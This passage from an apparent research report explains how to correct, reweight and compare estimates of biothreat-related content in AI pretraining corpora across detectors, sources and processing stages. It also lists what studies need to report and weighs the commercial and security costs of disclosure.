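Conversion starts with the errors of each detector on its own corpus. Let $q$ be the flagged share, $v$ the fraction of flagged documents that really have biothreat content (the detector's precision) and $m$ the fraction of unflagged documents that have it. The corrected share is

$$p = q\,v + (1-q)\,m.$$

A researcher can estimate $v$ by checking a random sample of flagged documents, and $m$ by checking a random sample of the rest. Both samples have to come from the corpus in question.

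The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* shows what happens if they don't. On web pages that the list had flagged, Llama judged 11.4% to be proxy content, which gives a corrected share of about 0.96% before adding anything for missed pages. The paper also reports a precision of 44% on a test set, and using that figure would give

$$8.42\% \times 0.44 \approx 3.7\%,$$

nearly four times as much. About 36% of the documents in the test set that O'Brien and colleagues built were proxy content, so a much larger fraction of the flags there were correct.

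*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is a more extreme case, though it measured general harm instead of biology. It used a classifier to score text from the Dolma 3 training mix and treated documents with a score of 3 or more as harmful. These made up 4.7% of documents after deduplication. Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with the top score of 5, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. It gave a lower score to 85% of the sampled documents that had scored 3, so they would no longer count as harmful.

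If that 15% held for every flagged document, the corrected share would be about 0.7% instead of 4.7%. The true correction depends on how many documents scored 3, 4 and 5. It also depends on the second model's labels, since the calculation uses no human labels.

Typical false positives included domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Most of these would rarely appear in a collection of academic papers, so the same classifier would probably make quite different errors there. A precision figure for each source is therefore much more useful than a single figure for a mixture.

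Researchers often check only the flagged documents, which leaves $m$ unknown. The keyword list leaves 91.6% of the corpus unflagged. If 0.1% of those pages contained proxy content, they would add 0.09 percentage points to the corrected share of 0.96%. If 1% did, the share would nearly double. If researchers checked 3,000 random unflagged pages and found no proxy content, they could be 95% confident that $m$ is below about 0.1%.

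The labelled documents also have to resemble real text. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a classifier that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. When they added it as a second step in the real filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the synthetic documents differed too much from real pretraining text. An error correction based on such documents could be wrong for the same reason.

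### Reweighting to a common mixture

If the share of biothreat content is known for each source, a reader can calculate the share in any mixture of those sources. A reader can then compare two corpora by listing their sources, estimating the share in each with the same detector, choosing one set of source weights for both corpora, and adding up the weighted shares. Epidemiologists use a similar method when they adjust death rates for age, so that a town with many pensioners doesn't look less healthy than it is.

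For the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 0.5, the web share is 0.94% and the share among papers is at most about 5.2%, a limit that follows from the totals for the two corpora. In a mixture of web pages with 5% papers by documents, the share is at most

$$0.95 \times 0.94\% + 0.05 \times 5.2\% \approx 1.15\%.$$

With 35% papers, it is at most

$$0.65 \times 0.94\% + 0.35 \times 5.2\% \approx 2.4\%.$$

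The annealing corpus is also 35% papers, but its published share is only 2.02%. The difference arises because 42% of its documents are instructions, encyclopedia articles and other text, and the 5.2% limit assumes the classifier flagged none of them. Replacing them with web pages adds 0.4 percentage points.

These results apply only to the classifier. With the keyword list, the web share is 8.42% and the upper limit for papers is about 21%, so the mixtures with 5% and 35% papers would have at most about 9% and 13%. This increase in papers doubles the upper limit for the classifier but raises it by only about 40% for the keyword list.

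The weights must be in the same unit as the shares. The papers in *Deep Ignorance* average 368 tokens, so if they made up 5% of a mixture's documents, they would make up 1.6% of its tokens. Full-length papers of 9,600 tokens would make up 29% of its tokens, though the 5.2% limit doesn't apply to papers of that length.

### Web text from different stages

Reweighting fails when a label such as "web text" covers pages at different stages of processing. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web pages, reports that one step, keeping only pages in the wanted language, removed 344 billion of 425 billion tokens (81%) in a sample from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot.

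An English-only detector would find almost nothing in the removed text, so the share of tokens it flags would rise about fivefold at this step. A reader who put the wrong figure into a weighted average would be off by the same factor.

The gap would probably be smaller if measured in pages. *FLUX* counts tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, which splits Russian or Chinese into many more tokens than English, so non-English pages make up an unusually large share of the token total.

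The next step in that pipeline, a set of heuristic rules based on Gopher's, affects documents and tokens very differently. The minimum-length rule accounted for 71% of the removed documents but only 8% of the removed tokens. The maximum-length rule removed 5,969 documents, which averaged almost 300,000 tokens each and made up 31% of the removed tokens. If some of these were long biology reports or databases, removing them would noticeably lower biology's share of tokens but barely change its share of documents.

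Quality filtering causes a similar problem. The 0.94% figure is for pages that passed DCLM's quality classifier, which had a relative retention of 2.1 for science pages and 1.2 for health pages in Wettig and colleagues' data. If the relative retention of biothreat pages was between these values, their share before the quality filter would have been between 0.45% and 0.78%. A mixture of pages from before the filter with 5% papers would have a biothreat share of at most 0.7% to 1.0%, instead of 1.15%.

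A researcher can treat web text at each stage as a separate source and measure its share directly. If the earlier text is no longer available, the researcher can use the odds rule to convert the share, but only with a relative retention measured for biothreat content or something very close to it.

### Running both detectors on one sample

When two studies used different detectors, the safest way to convert between their figures is to run both detectors on the same random sample of documents from each corpus. This gives the share of documents that each detector flags in each corpus, so the corpora can be compared using a single detector.

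A sample from only one corpus isn't enough to convert figures for another. In the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining corpus, the keyword share is 9.0 times the classifier share at a threshold of 0.5. Applying that ratio to the annealing corpus's keyword share of 9.36% gives an estimated classifier share of 1.04%. The actual share is 2.02%, because the ratio in that corpus is only 4.6. Sampling each source separately would be better than sampling each corpus as a whole, since anyone could then reweight the results to other mixtures.

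Random samples have to be fairly large when the share is small. To measure a share of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 38,000 documents. Running the keyword list on the whole corpus first can greatly reduce this number. If the second detector runs only on documents that the keyword list flagged, a sample of about 2,800 of those would give the same precision. If the two detectors are independent, the researcher also needs a sample of the unflagged documents, since the second detector may flag some that the first missed.

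This method also works when one corpus is private. A developer can run its own detector on a sample of a public corpus, such as DCLM-Baseline, and publish the result. Other researchers can then see how strict the detector is without access to the developer's training data.

### What a study has to report

A study's share can be converted only if readers know:

- the corpus, its version and the crawl dates
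- the processing steps in order, and the point at which the detector ran
- the languages in the corpus and those the detector can handle
- the type and scope of deduplication, and whether the counts include repeats added afterwards
- the detector, its version and threshold, the definition it applies, and how it handles long documents
- whether the researchers chose the threshold to remove a particular amount of text
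- the number of flagged documents, the tokens in those documents and, for token-level detectors, the number of flagged tokens, each with its total
- the share and size of each source, in each phase of training
- the error rates on random flagged and unflagged documents from each source, and who labelled them.

The counts matter because one classifier can give several figures for the same project. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, harmful documents make up 4.7% of deduplicated documents but 5.5% of training tokens (27.6 billion of 500 billion). The second figure counts tokens instead of documents and includes repeated copies. It may also reflect how the researchers selected the training tokens.

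*Deep Ignorance* meets more of these requirements than any other study in the table, but it does not report shares by source or by tokens, or error rates on random documents.

### Commercial and security costs

Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

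The competitive worry has some basis, because a share can give away part of a mixture. If a developer used the *Deep Ignorance* classifier and published a share of 1.15%, a competitor who knew the rates for web pages and papers could work backwards:

$$\frac{1.15 - 0.94}{5.2 - 0.94} \approx 5\%\text{ papers}.$$

Real mixtures have more sources and less certain rates, so the estimate would be much rougher. A list of shares by source would reveal more. It would also confirm, for instance, that the developer trained on books, which could matter in a copyright case. The developer can avoid both problems by publishing the detector's results on a public corpus, but this leaves the share in its own corpus unknown.

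Security is a stronger reason to withhold the detector than to withhold the figures. A keyword list or classifier that finds dangerous documents for removal can also find them for someone who wants to read them. Publishing the share, threshold, error rates and document counts doesn't create this problem, and people already know that virology papers contain more virology than ordinary web pages do.

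Some researchers already separate the two kinds of information. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training could undo filtering with fairly few resources in models that learn from protein sequences. The paper gives the rules for excluding sequences and the size of each resulting corpus, so readers can calculate how much was removed. It does not include the trained models, the filtered and removed data, or the code for the further training, all of which were withheld. Researchers must apply for access to WMDP's collection of proxy papers, which is not posted openly. Wallace and colleagues made a similar judgement about their gpt-oss experiments, arguing that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk as long as they shared only high-level details.

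A share is harder to verify when the developer withholds the detector. An outside auditor with access to the detector and the corpus could check the count and label a random sample, and the developer would need to publish only the results.
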